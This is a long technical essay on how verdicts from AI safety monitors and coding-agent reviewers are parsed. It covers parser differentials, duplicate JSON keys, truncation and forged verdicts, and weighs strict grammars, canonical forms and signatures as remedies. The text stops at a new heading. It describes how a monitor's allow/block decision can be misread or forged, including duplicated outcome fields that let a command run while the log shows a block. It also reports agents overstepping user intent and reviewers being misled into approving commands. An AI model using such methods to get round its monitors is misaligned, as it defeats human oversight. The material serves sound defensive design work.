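# Misread and forged verdicts from AI monitors: whether strict formats, canonical forms or rejection prevent them

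## How a monitor's verdict is written, read and acted on

An AI monitor is a language model that judges the inputs, outputs or actions of another system. Companies use monitors to filter what users ask chatbots and what the chatbots answer, and to decide whether a coding agent may run a command. A monitor that filters chat is often called a guard model, and one that grades answers in an evaluation is often called a judge. Each returns a verdict, which is a machine-readable decision such as allow or block, sometimes with a category or a reason.

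A language model can only produce text, so when one acts as a monitor, code called a parser has to turn its verdict into data before the system can allow or block anything. Even when the monitor judges correctly, the system can carry out a different decision if the parser misreads the verdict or two programs read it differently. Engineers have met the same fault in web addresses, security certificates and app packages since at least 2000. They usually respond by requiring a strict format, agreeing on a single way to write each message, and rejecting anything irregular.

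### From the judged content to the log

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and OpenAI's *Auto-review* each describe in some detail a monitor for coding agents, which are programs that write code and run commands on a user's computer. The monitor replaces the person who would otherwise have to click "approve" for each request. Anthropic had found that users accepted 93% of these requests.

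Anthropic sends its monitor the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands the agent proposes. It strips out the agent's own prose and everything the tools returned. OpenAI's reviewer receives more than this. It gets the exact request for approval and a compact transcript, which typically includes the agent's visible messages and relevant tool output.

Software then pastes this material into a prompt. *Content Safety*, a documentation page for NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails library, gives a typical template. It contains a list of principles, a slot for the user's message, and an instruction to begin the answer with "Yes" or "No" and then reason step by step. Whoever writes the message therefore writes part of the monitor's input.

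A monitor writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Anthropic's monitor works in two stages. The first produces a single token, "yes" to block or "no" to allow. If it produces "yes", a second stage receives the same input and reasons at length before it decides. Many monitors reason before every verdict. NVIDIA's library limits the reply to 1,024 tokens by default, and a monitor that uses them all on reasoning never writes its verdict.

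The model's programming interface returns a string and the reason the model stopped writing. In the case just described, the string is empty and the reason is "length". The parser reduces the string to a value that a program can branch on, often a single true or false.

The software then runs the command if OpenAI's reviewer approves it. If the reviewer denies it, the agent gets the reasons and an instruction to find a materially safer route or to stop and ask the user. To guard against repeated attempts, the software also counts denials and interrupts the agent after three in a row or ten within the last fifty reviews. Any other outcome resets the count of consecutive denials to zero, so a program that misread a denial as an approval would run the command and also reset that count.

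The final step is logging the verdict. Codex, the OpenAI agent that Auto-review serves, keeps transcripts of the review sessions by default, and according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the company exports approval decisions as log events for its security staff. Vaughan (2026), in *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI*, an article on an independent blog, shows how a business might feed the same decisions into its own audit system. Each verdict is therefore read at least twice, first by the code that acts on it at once and then by the tool an auditor uses weeks later. These are often different programs written in different languages.

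### Five formats for a verdict

Verdicts in public use come in at least five formats. The examples here are invented and harmless.

| Format | Example | How software gets a decision from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keyword in prose | `No. The user asks how to bake bread.` | Searches the reply for certain words |
| Fixed label | `SAFE` | Compares the label with a short list |
| Tagged text | `<answer>PASS</answer>` | Takes whatever stands between the tags |
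| JSON | `{"outcome": "allow", "rationale": "The command lists files."}` | Builds a set of named fields and looks one up |
| Numeric score | `12` | Compares the number with a threshold |

The keyword format is the loosest. NVIDIA's ready-made parser searches the reply for words, counting "safe" or "no" as safe and "unsafe" or "yes" as unsafe. If a monitor cleared a message by replying "Nothing here is unsafe", a parser that followed those rules would block the message. If a reply contains both "no" and "unsafe", the outcome depends on which rule the code applies first. Such replies can easily occur because NVIDIA's own template invites the monitor to keep reasoning in prose after its one-word answer.

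Even a one-word answer can be misread if the parser doesn't match the question. In NVIDIA's template, the question is whether the message violates the principles, so "yes" means block. If a team changed the question to "Is this message safe?" but kept the parser, it would block the messages the monitor labeled safe and allow the rest, even though every reply was well formed. NVIDIA warns users with a different prompt to change the parser's logic to match.

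Fixed labels leave less to interpretation. Mozilla.ai publishes a library of wrappers for guard models and documents one for an OpenAI model on a page titled *gpt-oss-safeguard*. The wrapper adds an instruction to the policy telling the model to end its reply with VIOLATION or SAFE. It converts the label to true or false and keeps both the raw label and the whole reply, including the reasoning. If it finds no label, it blocks and sets a separate mark for a parse failure, so anyone reading the record later can tell a violation from a missing verdict.

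Tags separate the verdict from the reasoning around it. In one prompt from Mozilla.ai's *prompt catalog*, the monitor checks a transcript against a list of rules and puts PASS or FAIL between answer tags. The prompt encloses the transcript in separate tags.

A verdict written in JSON, a text format for structured data that nearly every programming language can read, can hold more than the decision. Vaughan describes verdicts from OpenAI's reviewer as having four fields: risk, authorisation, outcome and rationale. A developer can add a schema, which specifies the fields a verdict must have and the values each may take.

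When a monitor returns a score, the software that reads it makes part of the decision. *Add guardian approval MVP*, the note to an early version of OpenAI's reviewer, describes software that approves an action only when the action's risk score is below 80. Because that threshold is set in the code, someone who finds only a score of 75 in a log cannot tell whether the action was allowed or blocked.

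### One object, three readings

A grammar, in the computer scientist's sense, is a formal definition of exactly which strings are valid. For a verdict with two labels it fits on one line:

`verdict = "SAFE" / "VIOLATION"`

The slash means "or". The grammar excludes "SAFE" followed by a full stop and, if it is case-sensitive, "Safe". JSON needs a longer grammar. *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017), the internet standard known as RFC 8259, sets it out in a few dozen rules. An object is a pair of curly brackets around zero or more members, separated by commas, and each member is a name, a colon and a value.

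Those rules admit the following object:

`{"colour": "red", "colour": "blue"}`

The grammar allows the two names to be the same, but the text accompanying it advises against this: "The names within an object SHOULD be unique." In internet standards, SHOULD in capitals marks a strong recommendation and MUST a requirement, so an object with a repeated name is discouraged but legal. Bray also wrote that when a sender ignores the advice, "the behavior of software that receives such an object is unpredictable". Many programs, he wrote, report only the last pair, others report an error, and some return every pair, including duplicates.

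All of this happens in software that people use. Python's standard JSON module returns blue. alexwlchan's *Handling JSON objects with duplicate names in Python* shows from the source code that the module first builds a list of both pairs, then converts it to a dictionary, Python's structure for looking up values by name. The conversion discards the earlier value without a warning.

Other programs keep the first value and return red. In Bishop Fox's *An Exploration of JSON Interoperability Vulnerabilities*, the security researcher Jake Miller surveyed 49 JSON parsers in ten groups of languages and listed seven that do this, among them jsonparser for Go and Jason for Elixir. He surveyed versions from around 2020, and some may have changed since. The database MySQL also kept the first value until Hatlen (2017) asked for it to keep the last, in *Use last-wins strategy for duplicate keys in JSON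 objects*.

A third group rejects the object. According to Go's *encoding/json/v2 Migration Guide*, the new JSON package, which arrived with Go 1.27, returns an error for repeated names, while the older package permits them. Trail of Bits' *Unexpected security footguns in Go's parsers* (2025) says the older one keeps the last value. One Go program can therefore read a colour from the object while another returns an error, even though both use official packages. The Go developers explained on The Go Blog that decoders in general have become stricter about ambiguous input, to reduce the chance that two implementations both succeed but produce different results.

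The JSON standard does not settle whether any of these readers breaks it. Bray wrote that a parser "MUST accept all texts that conform to the JSON grammar", and the object with two colours conforms. Taken literally, this means Go's new package breaks the standard, but the same document also mentions, without objection, that some implementations report an error. Ecma International's *The JSON Data Interchange Syntax*, the parallel standard for the same format, lets a conforming program add semantic restrictions. Fótyék (2025), in *RFC Errata*, reported the difference between the two standards on unique names as a contradiction, and a reviewer rejected the report the next day. Firm rules exist elsewhere. For instance, Bray (2015), in *The I-JSON Message Format*, defined a stricter profile of JSON in which objects MUST NOT have duplicate names.

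The red and blue readings are an example of a parser differential, in which two parsers accept the same input but read it differently. Ali and Smith's *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns* starts with a formal definition, in which two parsers accept a valid string and build different parse trees, the structures they find in the string. It then loosens the definition because, in several real cases, both parsers accepted a string that was invalid. This can happen with JSON too, since Bray's standard allows a parser to accept "non-JSON forms or extensions". The repeated colour departs from the formal definition in a different way. As the Python case shows, the text has one structure, and the disagreement comes from what programs do with that structure next.

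One of Ali and Smith's cases has the same layout as a monitor and its enforcer. Android had two parsers for app packages, one that verified the contents and one that extracted them. The verifying parser misread a length field as a signed number, so a large value became negative and the parser looked for the data in the wrong place. It could then verify harmless bytes while the other parser extracted harmful ones. JSON parsers can also disagree. In *Cross-language fuzzing framework for JSON parsers*, Kivalo and Ginzboorg (2026) tested pairs of parsers on malformed or ambiguous JSON and found discrepancies that an attacker could exploit in 59.7% of the pairs.

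If the duplicated key is `outcome` instead of `colour`, and its two values are "allow" and "block", the enforcing program may run a command while the log shows that the monitor blocked it. A schema may not catch this. Miller points out that implementations of JSON Schema, the usual tool for such checks, work on the object after parsing, when the duplicate has typically been removed.

### Three failures

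Three failures are easy to run together here, and a remedy for one can leave the others as they were.

An *unreadable* verdict gives the software no decision to act on, because the reply is empty, breaks off halfway or contains no label. The software detects the failure and falls back on a default, either letting the action proceed (failing open) or blocking it (failing closed).

An *ambiguous* verdict can be read in two ways, and the software acts on one of them. Two programs may read the verdict differently, as with the colours, or a single program may misread its intended meaning, as with "Nothing here is unsafe". This failure is hard to find because it can happen without any program reporting an error.

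A *wrong* verdict is clear to every reader but mistaken. Anthropic tested its monitor, running on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 52 real cases in which a coding agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The monitor's two stages together let 17% of them through. The first stage alone missed 6.6%, although its verdict is a single "yes" or "no", which a parser can hardly misread. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar mistakes by OpenAI's reviewer, which correctly denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overeager behaviour and approved the rest. Anthropic's sample is small and OpenAI's cases are synthetic, so neither result is a good estimate of how often these monitors err in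 daily use, but they show that wrong verdicts are common enough to worry about, with no parser at fault.

### Who can cause them

All three can happen by accident. A token limit can cut off a reply. A developer can change the question in the prompt but forget to update the parser, or upgrade a library and find that the new version handles repeated names differently. alexwlchan began investigating duplicates after a copy-and-paste mistake left one in a hand-edited file and a script silently erased the first value. He judged the problem too rare to guard against in most projects. That seems right for files that one person edits and one program reads, but less so for a verdict that several programs read and that someone may have a motive to corrupt.

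The first party with a motive to change the verdict is the author of the judged content, who may be a user, the agent whose command is under review, or a stranger whose web page the agent has read. This author normally has no access to the verdict and can only affect it by writing content that changes what the monitor writes. The content may make the monitor's reply too long or too garbled to parse. It may also lead to a *forged* verdict, one that the monitor never made. For example, if the monitor quotes the judged text in its reasoning and a parser searches the whole reply, the parser may pick up a quoted label instead of the monitor's own. Or the content may persuade the monitor. Trębacz and colleagues found cases in testing where their reviewer "could be misled into approving commands without user approval", and they do not expect systems of this kind ever to offer deterministic guarantees.

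To keep its monitor from being persuaded, Anthropic never shows it the agent's prose or tool output. As a result, the monitor cannot check where the agent got a particular file name or job number. When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool results, the monitor did worse on the company's test set of overeager actions. Showing it only the tool calls gave the fewest misses, but the monitor then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

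Any component that handles the bytes after the monitor has written them can also cause trouble, even if nobody intends harm. It might be a proxy, a message queue, a database or a routine that tidies up malformed output. Miller found a Java library that, when a name was repeated in an object, returned the first value if a program looked the name up but kept the second when the program wrote the object out again, so passing the object along changed its meaning. He also built a demonstration shop in which one service checked an order and forwarded the original text to a payment service with a different JSON parser. The customer had written an ambiguous order that the two services read differently, so the shop shipped goods worth $700 and charged $300.

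An attacker who controls a component can make it replace a well-formed "block" with a well-formed "allow". Every downstream parser will read the forged verdict the same way, so the attack does not depend on ambiguity.

The remedies act at different points between the writing of a verdict and the action taken on it. A strict grammar limits which strings count as a verdict, and a canonical form gives each verdict exactly one spelling. A rejection rule treats anything irregular as an unreadable verdict, so its value depends on what the system does by default when it can't read one. The question is which of the three failures each remedy removes, and whether it still does so when the cause is an author working through the model or a component that rewrites the bytes.

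## The case for a strict grammar

The fullest argument for a strict verdict format comes from language-theoretic security, or LangSec, a school of computer security that Len Sassaman and Meredith Patterson started in 2009 and developed with Sergey Bratus and others. *Language-theoretic Security*, the group's home page, attributes the internet's insecurity to improvised input handling. It proposes treating a program's valid inputs as a formal language, meaning a precisely defined set of strings, and having a recogniser accept or reject each input as a whole before any other code uses it.

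*The Seven Turrets of Babel* (Momot, Bratus and colleagues, 2016) turns this into rules for programmers. They should write a grammar for the inputs their program accepts and keep the language as simple as the task allows. The program should check every input in full, in code that does nothing else, and drop any invalid input without processing it further.

*The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) gives two reasons to keep the format simple. The first is that a complicated input format gives computing power to whoever writes the input. Many attacks feed a parser data that drives it through steps its programmers never planned, so that the data in effect becomes a program. A parser for one-word verdicts gives an attacker little such power, but the second reason applies directly to monitors. When components pass data to each other as bytes,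 the security of the whole system depends on every component reading those bytes the same way. The code that enforces a verdict and the tool that audits it are two such components, and a simpler format makes it easier to show that they read the verdict the same way.

A verdict grammar covers only what the monitor writes, so it can't prevent the monitor from misinterpreting what it reads, which is an old problem. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) argued in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* that an intrusion detection system, which watches the traffic going to a vulnerable program, can protect that program only by interpreting the traffic as the program does. An AI monitor that judges a shell command has the same problem, since the shell may do something the monitor did not expect.

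### Seven error patterns

Momot and colleagues sort input-handling errors into seven patterns. A verdict parser can have all seven, as the invented examples on the right show.

| Pattern | What goes wrong | A verdict parser with this error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shotgun parsing | Programmers scatter checks through the code that uses the input | It acts on the outcome, then finds that the rest of the verdict is missing |
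| Non-minimalist input handling | The parser has more power than the language needs | It runs the reply as Python code to extract two fields |
| Overly complex input language | No general method can show that two parsers agree | It takes its verdict from a paragraph of free prose |
| Differing interpretations | Two parsers read the same input differently | The enforcer gets "allow" and the audit tool gets "block" |
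| Incomplete specification | The format leaves some cases open | It expects "Yes" or "No", and nobody has decided what "Yes and no" means |
| Overloaded field | One field carries two kinds of information | It stores a missing risk score as 0 |
| Permissive processing | The program accepts input it knows to be invalid | It adds the missing bracket to a truncated verdict and carries on |

The overloaded field looks the most harmless and may be the easiest to introduce by accident. Momot and colleagues cite a flaw in NTP, the protocol computers use to set their clocks. The field that named a cryptographic key could also hold a value meaning that no authentication was required, and the sender chose the value. Similarly, if a missing risk score were stored as 0, a rule like that of OpenAI's early reviewer, which approved any action scoring below 80, would approve the action. The remedy is to record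 the second fact in a separate field, as Mozilla.ai's wrapper does for parse failures.

The advice on permissive processing allows for a sender that keeps breaking the format. If the receiver has to put up with it, Momot and colleagues would have the designers add the variant to the grammar. Suppose a monitor often writes "Safe" where the format requires "SAFE". The team can declare both spellings valid, so that everyone who writes a reader knows about both. If the team instead added an exception to just one reader, the others would either reject the verdict or interpret it by guesswork.

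Momot and colleagues reviewed the 47 vulnerabilities reported between January 2015 and June 2016 in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, and judged that a design free of the seven patterns would have averted 35 of them. They attributed 13 to shotgun parsing, 11 to processing invalid input, and none to an overly complex language. The total is a rough estimate, because they were applying their own theory with hindsight to a single library. The breakdown is more useful because it shows that much of the benefit came from checking the whole input first and rejecting what failed. A team can do that without knowing any language theory, though it would need the theory to establish that two parsers agree.

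### When two grammars can be compared

Suppose one team writes a verdict grammar for the enforcing program and another writes one for the audit tool. Whether anyone can check that the two grammars define the same language depends on how complicated the language is. *Seventy Years of Parsing* (Lucas, Anantharaman and Smith, 2026) collects the known results.

For a finite language the answer is easy, at least in principle: write out both lists of strings and compare them.

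A language is *regular* if a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise it by reading one character at a time, with no other memory. "One or more category codes, separated by commas" is regular, even though it allows infinitely many strings. A program can compare two regular languages by working out which pairs of states their machines can reach when both read the same input. There are finitely many pairs, so it can check them all. If the machines can reach a pair in which one accepts and the other rejects, the languages differ, and the input that leads there is a string that belongs to only one of them. Otherwise the languages are the same.

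A machine of this kind cannot match brackets nested to any depth, because it would have to track an unlimited number of open brackets. With a stack, the machine can add a marker for each opening bracket and remove one for each closing bracket. If the machine never has more than one possible move, the language is *deterministic context-free*. JSON's grammar is in this class. It is again possible to decide whether two grammars define the same language, but this took much longer to prove. Ali and Smith date the result to 1997. Momot and colleagues, who recommend staying within this class, concede that the method is "hardly practical" for software developers.

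The wider class of *context-free* languages also includes those for which the machine has to guess. One example is the set of even-length strings that read the same backwards, such as "abba". A machine could put the first half on a stack and check the second half against it, but it has to guess where the middle is because nothing in the string marks it. For context-free languages in general, the comparison is undecidable, meaning no algorithm gives the right answer for every pair of grammars, though particular pairs may still be easy.

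A designer who has ruled out ambiguity can't rely on the 1997 result without also checking that the language is deterministic. A grammar is ambiguous if it can analyse some string in two ways. In "if A then if B then X else Y", for example, the "else" could belong to either "if". *CBCL* (O'Connor, 2026), a paper on a message language for AI agents, correctly states that every deterministic context-free language has an unambiguous grammar. The converse is false, because the strings that read the same backwards have an unambiguous grammar but don't form a deterministic language. Sassaman and colleagues' technical report overlooks this when it describes, in passing, every unambiguous context-free grammar as deterministic.

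A larger gap between the theory and ordinary software is that the results concern grammars, whereas most parsers are handwritten programs. Rice's theorem rules out any general method for determining which strings arbitrary code accepts. LangSec's proponents therefore want programmers to generate the parser from the grammar, or at least to write it with a library that makes the code follow the grammar rule by rule.

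### The same strings, different data

Even a proof that two parsers accept the same strings would not show that they interpret those strings the same way. Two programs may both accept "10 − 5 − 2", but one gets 3 by grouping the first two numbers and the other gets 7 by grouping the last two. Ali and Smith call grammars *weakly equivalent* if they accept the same strings and *structurally equivalent* if they also build matching parse trees. The textbook results above are about weak equivalence, but someone comparing verdict parsers wants structural equivalence.

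The stronger property is decidable for all context-free grammars, including those for which weak equivalence is undecidable. Ali and Smith use a method from work published in 1968, which puts a pair of brackets around whatever each rule of the grammar produces. One grammar then produces the sum as "[[10 − 5] − 2]" and the other as "[10 − [5 − 2]]", leaving out the brackets around single numbers. The brackets record the tree in the string, so two grammars that build different trees produce different strings. The bracketed languages are also deterministic, so an algorithm can compare them.

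Matching trees don't guarantee matching decisions either. Ali and Smith describe a flaw in GitLab, a code-hosting service, in which a proxy and the server behind it could parse a web request identically but handle it differently. One header made the server treat the request as another type. The proxy ignored that header and let through a request it should have rewritten. A monitor's verdicts could have the same problem, because a grammar doesn't determine what a category means. Two programs could both extract category 6 from a verdict when one team's list has it as a reason to block and the other's has it as a reason to make a note.

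### A language of 16,384 verdicts

A verdict format can be small enough to avoid most of these difficulties. Suppose a monitor sorts unsafe content into 14 categories, labelled a to n. It writes either `safe.` or `unsafe:` followed by the letters of the categories that apply and a full stop:

`verdict = "safe." / "unsafe:" letters "."`

Here `letters` means one or more of the letters a to n, in alphabetical order and without repeats. So `unsafe:bfk.` is valid, while `unsafe:kb.`, `unsafe:bb.` and `unsafe:.` are not.

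Each letter is either present or absent, which gives 2^14 combinations. One of these is the empty combination, which the grammar forbids after `unsafe:`. Adding the single string `safe.` makes the number of valid verdicts

1 + (2^14 − 1) = 16,384.

The full list of valid verdicts takes up about a quarter of a megabyte, so a team can run every string on it through the enforcing program and the audit tool and compare the resulting decisions and categories. This test finds any valid verdict that the two programs read differently. It requires no proofs about grammars and no access to either program's source code, and the team can repeat it whenever someone upgrades a library. If the test also compares what each program would do with the verdict, it catches the mismatched category lists.

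The fixed order greatly reduces the number of ways to write a decision. If the monitor could list the letters in any order, the same 16,384 decisions would have about 237 billion spellings. If it could also repeat letters, the number would be infinite.

The full stop makes every truncated verdict invalid. Without it, a reply of `unsafe:bfk` that lost its last two characters would become `unsafe:b`, a valid verdict with two categories missing. Momot and colleagues likewise recommend that parsers reject input that lacks its closing marker, rather than add the marker themselves.

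Testing every valid verdict leaves the invalid ones untested, and there are infinitely many of those. Two readers could agree on all 16,384 valid strings and still differ over `Unsafe:b.` if only one of them ignores capitalization. Invalid input also caused parsers to disagree in several of Ali and Smith's cases. Because this language is so small, each reader can avoid the problem by storing the valid strings in a table and rejecting any reply that doesn't exactly match an entry. Lucas and colleagues note that most real formats are also finite in theory, but that their tables "would have more entries than atoms in the universe".

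A free-text reason puts a verdict in that position at once. Consider this one in JSON:

`{"outcome": "block", "reason": "The command deletes the user's backups."}`

If the reason is exactly 200 printable ASCII characters long, there are more than 10^395 possible reasons, so nobody can test two readers on every verdict any longer. JSON also lets the sender write a letter either as itself or as a numeric code, so the same reason can be written in many ways. The grammar can still be simple, because an object with fixed fields in a fixed order and no nesting is a regular language, whatever text the reason contains.

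A grammar that fixes the fields and their order prevents JSON's problem with repeated names, because it rejects an object with two outcome fields. But if an object can have any number of fields with any names, no context-free grammar can express the rule that no name may occur twice. Checking that rule means comparing every name with every other. Momot and colleagues consider JSON acceptable if designers avoid complicated dependencies between its parts, and a ban on repeated names is one such dependency.

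The monitor's stated reason is also the part of a verdict most exposed to the judged content, because it may quote that content. If the quotation contains a quotation mark and the monitor fails to escape it, the string ends early and the parser treats the rest of the quotation as part of the verdict's structure. The safest arrangement would be to send the short verdict on its own and put the explanation in a separate message that no program acts on. However, auditors would then have to match the two messages, and a coding agent that is supposed to learn from a refusal would still need to see the explanation.

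### A language model as the sender

LangSec developed around network protocols and file formats, where software normally writes the messages. Von Hippel and Miyazono argue in *Research Report* (2025) for extending it to language models, saying that AI security is "inherently" a LangSec problem. They focus on structured output, where a model has to fill in a format such as JSON, and on tool use, where its text makes a program do something. Developers tend to extend the parsers for such output bit by bit as users ask for features, and to run them alongside the main application without isolation. An attacker who can influence the model's input may then be able to make it write something the parser mishandles.

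To show how common this is, they asked Maitai, a company that hosts and routes language models, to analyse its customers' traffic. About 21.2% of requests involved structured output and 32.7% involved tool calls, with little overlap, so roughly half of all requests produced text for a program to parse. These figures come from one company, and the paper doesn't break them down by purpose, so they don't show how many requests were for verdicts.

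Their survey is weaker evidence. They questioned five founders of AI start-ups, all backed by the investment firm Y Combinator, through the firm's private network. Four used structured output or a specialised language, and one had developed a custom parser. Four expressed concerns about security. Von Hippel and Miyazono call the results anecdotal, and five founders backed by one investor can't tell us much about the industry.

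Their most useful observation for monitors concerns the common practice of asking the model for an object with certain fields, parsing whatever comes back and converting it to the expected type. Depending on the code, a bad reply may raise an error or produce an object of the right shape with some values undefined. In JavaScript, a test such as "if blocked" treats an undefined value as false, so a program that relied on it would let the action through when the field was missing, although the monitor had never approved it. Checking the complete object before using any field would prevent this.

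They suggest that developers enforce such checks through "type contracts", which could include any condition a programmer can write, and that researchers could extend the methods for [holding a model to a grammar](#) to more powerful classes of language. This is in tension with the principle of keeping the language as simple as possible, but the two are compatible if a simple recogniser runs first and the elaborate conditions apply only to what it accepts. Momot and colleagues handle checksums and signatures this way.

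CBCL, a message language that O'Connor presented at a LangSec workshop in 2026, follows the principle. AI agents use it to exchange messages such as `(tell @bob "The build has finished")`. It has eight basic message types, and agents can define new ones and teach them to each other. A definition can't refer to itself, directly or through other definitions; it must stay within limits on nesting, size and time; and it can't redefine a basic type. These rules keep the language deterministic context-free however many extensions the agents add.

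O'Connor proved this with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, along with the fact that his parser accepts exactly the messages that the grammar defines. A separate version in the programming language Rust, meant for everyday use, takes under 400 nanoseconds to process a simple message from start to finish, so the checks add almost nothing to the time a language model needs to write one. Even here, the evidence that the Rust parser agrees with the proven one comes partly from tests.

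CBCL shows that a strict grammar is practical and can leave room for the language to grow, but the grammar doesn't make the contents of a message safe. O'Connor acknowledges that the language guarantees syntax and not shared meaning, and that programs may still handle unusual Unicode characters differently. He is more optimistic about prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a text take control of a model that reads it, because his parser never confuses instructions with data. This is true of the parser, but the quoted text in a `tell` message can contain anything, and a language model that reads it may still follow instructions in it.

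### Formats that outgrow the theory

The main objection to LangSec is that useful formats don't stay simple. Lucas and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the approach, classified eleven widely used formats and protocols. Web addresses are regular and JSON is context-free, but the other nine, including PNG images, ZIP archives, PDF documents and the protocols that carry web traffic, are not context-free. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most mathematical models of parsing "are insufficient in practice".

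Formats often go beyond what a context-free grammar can describe because they use length fields, which state how many bytes of data follow, as in "3aaa", so that the program knows where to stop. A context-free grammar can't express the rule that the number must match the amount of data if the number can be any size. Similar problems can arise when a format stores the position of a piece of data elsewhere in the file, or lets the sender choose the string that marks the end of a section. Experts can disagree about where a format belongs. Momot and colleagues list Protocol Buffers, Google's format for structured data, among those that can be kept within the deterministic context-free class, while Lucas and colleagues place it outside the context-free languages.

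This is a serious objection for file formats, since nobody can redesign PDF to make it easier to parse. Some researchers have responded by defining new classes of language that allow length fields and are still quick to recognise.

Verdicts are different because the people who build the monitor usually choose the format too. They have no old files to support and no images to pack, and a decision with a few categories needs neither length fields nor nesting. The format can also grow a fair amount before a computer can no longer test two readers on every string it allows. Adding one of four risk levels to every verdict in the example would give 65,536 strings, and adding a whole-number score from 0 to 100 instead would give about 1.65 million, which is still few enough to test.

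The hardest addition to refuse is probably an identifier that ties each verdict to the request it answers. A fixed-length identifier keeps the language regular, but one long enough to be unique creates too many possible verdicts to test them all, so a team would have to test the decision and the identifier separately. The grammar also can't check that the identifier is correct. O'Connor reports the same limit in CBCL, whose grammar can't check that a reply's thread number matches an earlier message. The enforcing program has to match the identifier to the request after parsing, or a valid `safe.` written about one command could release another.

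## The case for a canonical form and a single parse

Two programs can disagree about a verdict only if both interpret it. A strict grammar makes them more likely to interpret it the same way. Another approach is to have one program interpret the monitor's reply and every other program rely on the result, so that the others have nothing left to interpret, or only something too simple to misread.

### Rewriting, sharing and signing

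Suppose a monitor writes its verdict in JSON and a small program, the gateway, receives it first. An enforcing program and an audit tool both need the result.

The gateway can parse the monitor's reply, rewrite the data in canonical form (the one agreed way to write it), and forward only the new text. If the monitor repeated a field, the gateway either rejects the reply or keeps one value, so later programs never receive the other. Those programs still have to parse the text and rely on everyone who handled it on the way, but it contains few of the irregularities that parsers interpret differently. The gateway must not forward the original reply. Miller's demonstration shop failed because its first service checked the customer's text and then forwarded that same text.

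Rewriting works only if the gateway writes the text correctly. Hermerschmidt, Kugelmann and Rumpe (2015), in *Towards More Security in Data Exchange*, express the requirement as an equation:

parse(unparse(x)) = x

Here x is the data and "unparse" means writing it as text. The equation has to hold even if an attacker chose some of the data. Programs often break it by pasting values into a template without escaping the quotation marks in them. Hermerschmidt and colleagues propose adding an escape table for each kind of field to the grammar and generating both the parser and the unparser from that grammar, so application programmers don't have to remember to escape anything.

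If the enforcing code runs inside the gateway, the gateway can pass it the parsed object instead of text, so no second parser is involved. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz reported in November 2026 that, of the defences they tested on agents' tool calls, only a single shared parse held throughout. However, to send the object to another machine or store it in a log, the gateway has to turn it back into text, which another program will have to parse. The object should also be simple. Unlike the objects in Miller's Java library, a single true-or-false value can't change meaning when a program writes it out.

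Finally, the gateway can use a secret key to compute a digital signature from the exact bytes of the verdict. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the bytes haven't changed. Receivers check the signature before parsing, so a proxy or message queue without the secret key can't replace "block" with "allow" unnoticed. But the signature doesn't determine how receivers parse the bytes. If the gateway signs the object with two colours, both readers will find the signature valid, and one will still read red and the other blue.

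All three designs spread the gateway's mistakes. If the gateway misreads "Nothing here is unsafe" as "block", every later program will use the same wrong decision.

### A canonical form for JSON

JSON has no canonical form of its own. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *RFC 8785*, define one called the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, or JCS. Take this invented verdict:

`{ "risk": 40.0, "outcome": "block", "reason": "Deletes the caf\u00e9 photos" }`

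A program that follows the scheme turns it into:

`{"outcome":"block","reason":"Deletes the café photos","risk":40}`

The program removes the spaces between the parts of the object and writes each string by fixed rules. It writes "é", for example, as the letter itself and not as the code `\u00e9`. It escapes only quotation marks, backslashes and control characters such as line breaks, using the escape the scheme specifies for each. Unicode can represent "é" as a single character or as an "e" followed by an accent, and JCS deliberately preserves whichever the sender used. Two reasons that look identical on screen can therefore have different canonical forms.

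Numbers follow the rules of JavaScript, which give each value one spelling: 40.0 becomes 40, 2e-3 becomes 0.002 and 1E30 becomes 1e+30. JavaScript stores numbers with about 16 significant digits and rounds longer ones. This could matter if a verdict contains a request number. Requests 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 would both become 9007199254740992, so an "allow" for one would have the same canonical form as an "allow" for the other. Rundgren and colleagues require programs to put such long numbers in strings.

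Next, the program sorts the fields by name, including those in nested objects, but keeps lists in their original order. It sorts by the characters' numeric codes in UTF-16, the encoding that JavaScript and Java use for text. Sorting by UTF-8 codes would put some unusual characters in a different order and so produce different bytes, but this hardly matters for field names like "outcome". Finally, the program encodes the whole text in UTF-8.

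JCS assumes that its input is I-JSON, the stricter JSON profile that Bray defined in RFC 7493. I-JSON's ban on repeated names applies after decoding, so `"colour"` and `"\u0063olour"` count as the same name. The profile also specifies that the order of fields doesn't affect the meaning, so a canonicalizer may sort them. A contributor to the IETF mailing-list discussion *Plain text JSON digital signatures* wrote that "nobody likes I-JSON", but said that in practice people have to stay within its limits when they use JSON.

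A programmer can easily forget to check for repeated names. Rundgren and colleagues require programs to verify that a message is I-JSON before acting on it, but they also designed JCS to work with existing parsers, and many of those silently discard one of the values when a name is repeated. The canonicalizer then receives an object with a single colour and cannot detect that there were two. The signing procedure suggested in the RFC allows the message to be sent as originally written, with the signature added as another field. If a component inserted a second colour on the way, a verifier whose parser discarded the insertion would find the signature valid, while another program reading the same text might use the inserted value.

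A receiver can close this gap with ordinary tools if the sender transmits the canonical form, which the RFC permits. The receiver parses the message, canonicalizes the result and compares it with the bytes that arrived. If the message contained two colours, the canonicalized text contains only one, so the two don't match and the receiver rejects the message.

Canonicalization can also make a valid signature fail. Rundgren and colleagues describe a parser that converts a time into a date object and later writes the same time back with milliseconds added. The bytes have changed, so the signature no longer matches. A verdict with a timestamp could fail the same way. This would be a nuisance but not a danger, provided the system blocks the action when a check fails.

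A JSON object signed over its canonical form is still ordinary JSON, so people can read it in a log, and an auditor can verify it even if a database has rearranged the fields. The draft *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), submitted to the IETF, applies this to records of decisions. Each receipt consists of a payload and a signature over the payload's canonical form.

### The case for signing bytes

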